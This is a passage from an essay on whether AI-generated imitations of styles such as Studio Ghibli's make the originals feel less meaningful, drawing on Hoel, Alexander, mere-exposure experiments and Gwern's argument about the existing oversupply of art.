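Benjamin was writing about copies of existing works, whereas a generator makes new pictures in an existing style. In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator that could redraw any photograph in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio, and the results spread across the internet within days. In *Welcome to the semantic apocalypse*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel describes trying it on a photograph of his children reading. He was delighted at first, but by the third picture he felt "a creeping sadness". He compares a Ghibli scene that took an artist 15 months with an imitation he made in 30 seconds. The imitation was clearly worse, but he thinks enough near-copies will make the originals feel less meaningful.

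Hoel compares this to semantic satiation, in which a word repeated many times starts to sound like meaningless noise. Scientists don't fully understand why this happens. Neurons may respond less strongly with each repetition, and attention may shift from the word's meaning to its sound. He fears that people who see a style repeated millions of times will similarly notice only its surface.

However, a repeated word usually regains its meaning within minutes. Hoel's own family is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory. His children choose *My Neighbor Totoro* every weekend and know the scenes by heart, yet they still jump up and down when the music starts. He loves it too, so repeated viewing hadn't worn out the real film. He predicted that the imitations would make it feel more distant, but he published the essay before that weekend's viewing, so it doesn't report whether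 they did. He also mentions other people who say the originals now feel less valuable to them. Their reports deserve some weight, but people who felt no change had little reason to post about it.

Montclair State University's *Ghibli AI Trend Social Media Analysis* (2025) counted about six negative posts about "Ghibli AI" for every positive one, and many of the negative ones expressed concern about authenticity. Joy was still the most consistent emotion in the posts. These figures describe reactions to the trend, and someone who hated the trend may have enjoyed the films as much as ever.

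Seeing many imitations could also make people value the originals more. A reader commenting on The Intrinsic Perspective reported appreciating admired artists far more than before. The demonstrations that Thomas Edison's company staged from 1915 to 1925 also came up in the comments. Audiences reportedly couldn't tell a live singer from a phonograph, though the singers had learned to sound more like the machine. A phonograph would fool nobody today, because people have learned to hear what it leaves out. People who see a lot of imitation Ghibli might likewise learn to notice what is missing from it.

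### Alexander's reply

In his reply to Hoel, Alexander argues that technology has made art less special many times before. When one of Filippo Lippi's Madonnas was new, a visitor had to talk his way into the Medici house in Florence to see it. Anyone can now look at a dozen Lippis on Wikipedia, but hardly anyone does. Medieval pilgrims sometimes collapsed in rapture when they reached Jerusalem, but Alexander left after three days to see the architecture in Tel Aviv.

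He thinks he has lost something deep because music is now so easy to hear, though he can't wish that nobody had invented the phonograph. He also rejects the defence that having more music makes up for feeling less about each piece. He says people wouldn't accept the same reasoning about love, since a thousand pleasant one-night stands don't add up to one passionate affair.

A more hopeful defence is that when one form becomes easy to produce, it makes new forms possible. Ghibli's films depended on mass-produced images and music. Karnofsky's rankings partly support this defence, because acclaimed television shows and games became more common while acclaimed films and albums became rarer. But Alexander doubts that new forms will always compensate. If AI becomes better than every human artist, and a data centre can run 100,000 copies of it at ten times human speed, he sees no reason why anything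 should stay rare, and a new form might become commonplace almost as soon as somebody invented it.

Alexander's own answer is to pay attention, an idea he takes from G. K. Chesterton, who held that the thousandth sunset could be as beautiful as the first. Someone who has grown numb to symphonies can still listen closely to Mozart. Alexander accepts that this is advice for individuals and that some people won't manage it, so society may need another remedy. Abundance also makes the advice harder to follow, because a streaming subscriber has to decide not to skip to something else, while a teenager with only three records replays them for lack of anything else.

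In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste*, Alexander considers the related idea that by the hundredth Renaissance statue, a viewer has got whatever such statues can give. He replies that art lovers don't act as if they believe this, since they would flock to see a newly discovered Michelangelo. He himself would be overjoyed if somebody found a hundred lost Chesterton poems. If it turned out that one person in twenty could write equally good ones, he would read them until he got bored, but he doesn't know how long that would take or whether it would ever happen.

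### What repeated viewing does to liking

Psychologists have studied a small part of this question. The "mere exposure effect", which Robert Zajonc made famous in 1968, is people's tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even if they don't remember it.

Cutting (2003) tested whether this helps explain why people admire famous paintings. He took 66 pictures connected with Gustave Caillebotte, a painter who bought his Impressionist friends' work, and matched each with another by the same artist, on a similar subject and usually from around the same time. He and an assistant then searched Cornell University's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of these 132 pictures in 980 books. Adults tended to prefer the picture in each pair that had been reproduced more often. Cézanne's *The Hanged Man's House*, for example, appeared 165 times and its partner 30 times, and 65%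 of the adults in the first study preferred it, compared with 28% of the children. Across all the pairs, children's preferences were unrelated to how often the pictures appeared.

Publishers may reproduce the better pictures more often, and children may be worse at recognising them, so Cutting also controlled the exposure himself. Throughout a university course on visual perception, he showed students paintings for a couple of seconds each, without comment, with the lesser-known ones appearing four times as often as the famous ones. By the end, these students chose the lesser-known paintings more often than students who hadn't seen the slides.

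*How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes another experiment, in which people repeatedly viewed paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whom critics regard as a master of kitsch. People came to like the Kinkades less, but not the Millais paintings. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on the quality of the art, and suggest repeated viewing as a rough test of whether art is bad.

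One good painter and one bad one are a weak basis for such a test. While planning a follow-up, the researchers considered using Armen Eloyan's crude-looking paintings as examples of bad art, but dropped them because they had grown to like the pictures. If researchers exclude paintings for that reason, they are bound to find that people don't grow to like bad art.

Neither experiment gives much support to the idea that repetition makes good pictures less appealing. But both tested only limited exposure. Seeing a slide for a few seconds several times a term is very different from seeing a style in every advert and family photograph. Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, also notes that participants usually judged the pictures in less than a second. The philosopher Richard Wollheim, by contrast, spent about two hours with a painting before judging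 it. Repetition could therefore make a picture much less moving while barely changing the quick ratings these experiments measured.

Nanay identifies a more important gap. Both experiments repeated the same pictures, but Hoel's claim is about seeing many different pictures in one style and then returning to the original. Nanay gives some reasons to expect liking to increase in that case too. In one study, people who had seen several faces came to like a composite of them that they had never seen. He also suggests that critics who grew up on the films of Antonioni and Bergman favour later directors who compose shots in a similar way. If he is right, seeing imitation Ghibli pictures for a month might make *Totoro* more appealing.

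But Nanay adds that people usually see great paintings in museums and art books, where the setting suggests that the work is good. Greetings cards and memes don't do this. If most of the imitations are more like Kinkade than Millais, people may get tired of them and then of anything that looks similar. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group hundreds of Ghibli imitations over several weeks and another group the same number of unrelated pictures, then asking both how much *Totoro* moved them. They would need to ask again a few months later, in case the effect wears off as it does with words.

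### A lifetime of good books already

The oversupply of art that Hoel fears began long before generative tools. In *Culture Is Not About Esthetics*, the essayist Gwern compares it to a world in which everyone gets 100 free apples a week, so a farmer who brings another truckload to market is wasting his work. Gwern's example is the set of about 100 novels that won science fiction's two main prizes over fifty years. At one a week, they would take two years to read, or about eight years with the sequels, prequels and runners-up. All these books are a tiny part of one genre. Someone who spends ten hours a week on art for sixty years has 31,200 hours, enough for 3,900 novels at eight hours each, with no time left for music or films.

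Gwern concludes that society should discourage new fiction, but warns readers not to take this conclusion too seriously. New fiction costs money to make, and old books would satisfy readers just as well. New books can even do harm by taking time from better ones. Gwern read a recent fantasy trilogy by Brandon Sanderson before an older series by Gene Wolfe, and enjoyed Wolfe's more.

Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that one year's extra songs were worth very little to American buyers, which is consistent with this. But listeners might miss new music far more if it stopped for thirty years.

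There is also a tension within the argument. Gwern wants people to read the best old books, which means trusting the critics and prize juries who picked them out. Yet the same essay uses Cutting's classroom study and the Music Lab experiment to argue that people's rankings are close to random. If they are, a list of classics isn't much of a guide either. (Music Lab's best songs never did very badly, so quality matters more than Gwern allows.)

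Gwern concedes that a young form such as video games may not have enough masterpieces yet, and grants some force to the objection that an old work may not be a good substitute for a new one.

### Work about the present, and people to share it with

A blog post, A Nice Place to Live's *Response to Gwern* (2014), gives two reasons why old work may not be enough. Someone who speaks only the language of a small, poor country may not have enough existing work to choose from. New artists can also write about things that older ones couldn't or didn't, such as openly gay lives, factory farming or the latest privacy laws. Gwern answers a similar objection by arguing that non-fiction discusses new developments better and that fiction can mislead people. That may be true if people read novels for information, but a teenager who wants a film about growing up with a phone isn't looking for a report on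 the subject.

The game designer Frank Lantz, whom Alexander quotes, goes further and says a work's meaning is inseparable from the time and the conversation it came from. On this view, a flawless new novel in the style of 1925 would lack something the novels of 1925 gave their first readers.

People also want to talk about what they have seen. Gwern quotes the economist Tyler Cowen on what would happen if the law banned new art and had works from 30 or 50 years ago re-released. Cowen expected people to adjust, and thought some of the old best-sellers would be in demand again, if only because "people wish to share common cultural experiences". So sharing doesn't strictly require new work, but a new film has something a catalogue of old ones lacks, a release date, which makes it easy to get millions of people to watch the same thing in the same week.

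Generative tools could help with the first of these wishes and hinder the second. They could make it affordable to produce a drama in a language with too few speakers to support a film industry, or a comedy about last week's news. But if a million people each generate a series to their own taste, they won't have seen the same episodes as their friends and can't discuss them together.

If Gwern is even half right, people should be less afraid of generative tools and less hopeful about them. Listeners had tens of millions of songs to choose from before the first good song generator, so most of any effect that unlimited choice has on the pleasure of music had already happened. The abundance Beato compares to tap water came from Spotify, and ten million more songs won't add much to it. By the same reasoning, a few hundred more exceptional albums a year would do little for a listener who will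 never get through the ones she already has.

The hope that generated work will give people more good art is more convincing where little work already exists, as in small languages, new forms and stories about the present. For a style that people love and nothing else can replace, such as Studio Ghibli's, the fear that imitations will spoil the originals is more convincing. The studio has made only about two dozen feature films, and if imitations did spoil them for someone, a lifetime's supply of other good films would do little to make up for the loss.
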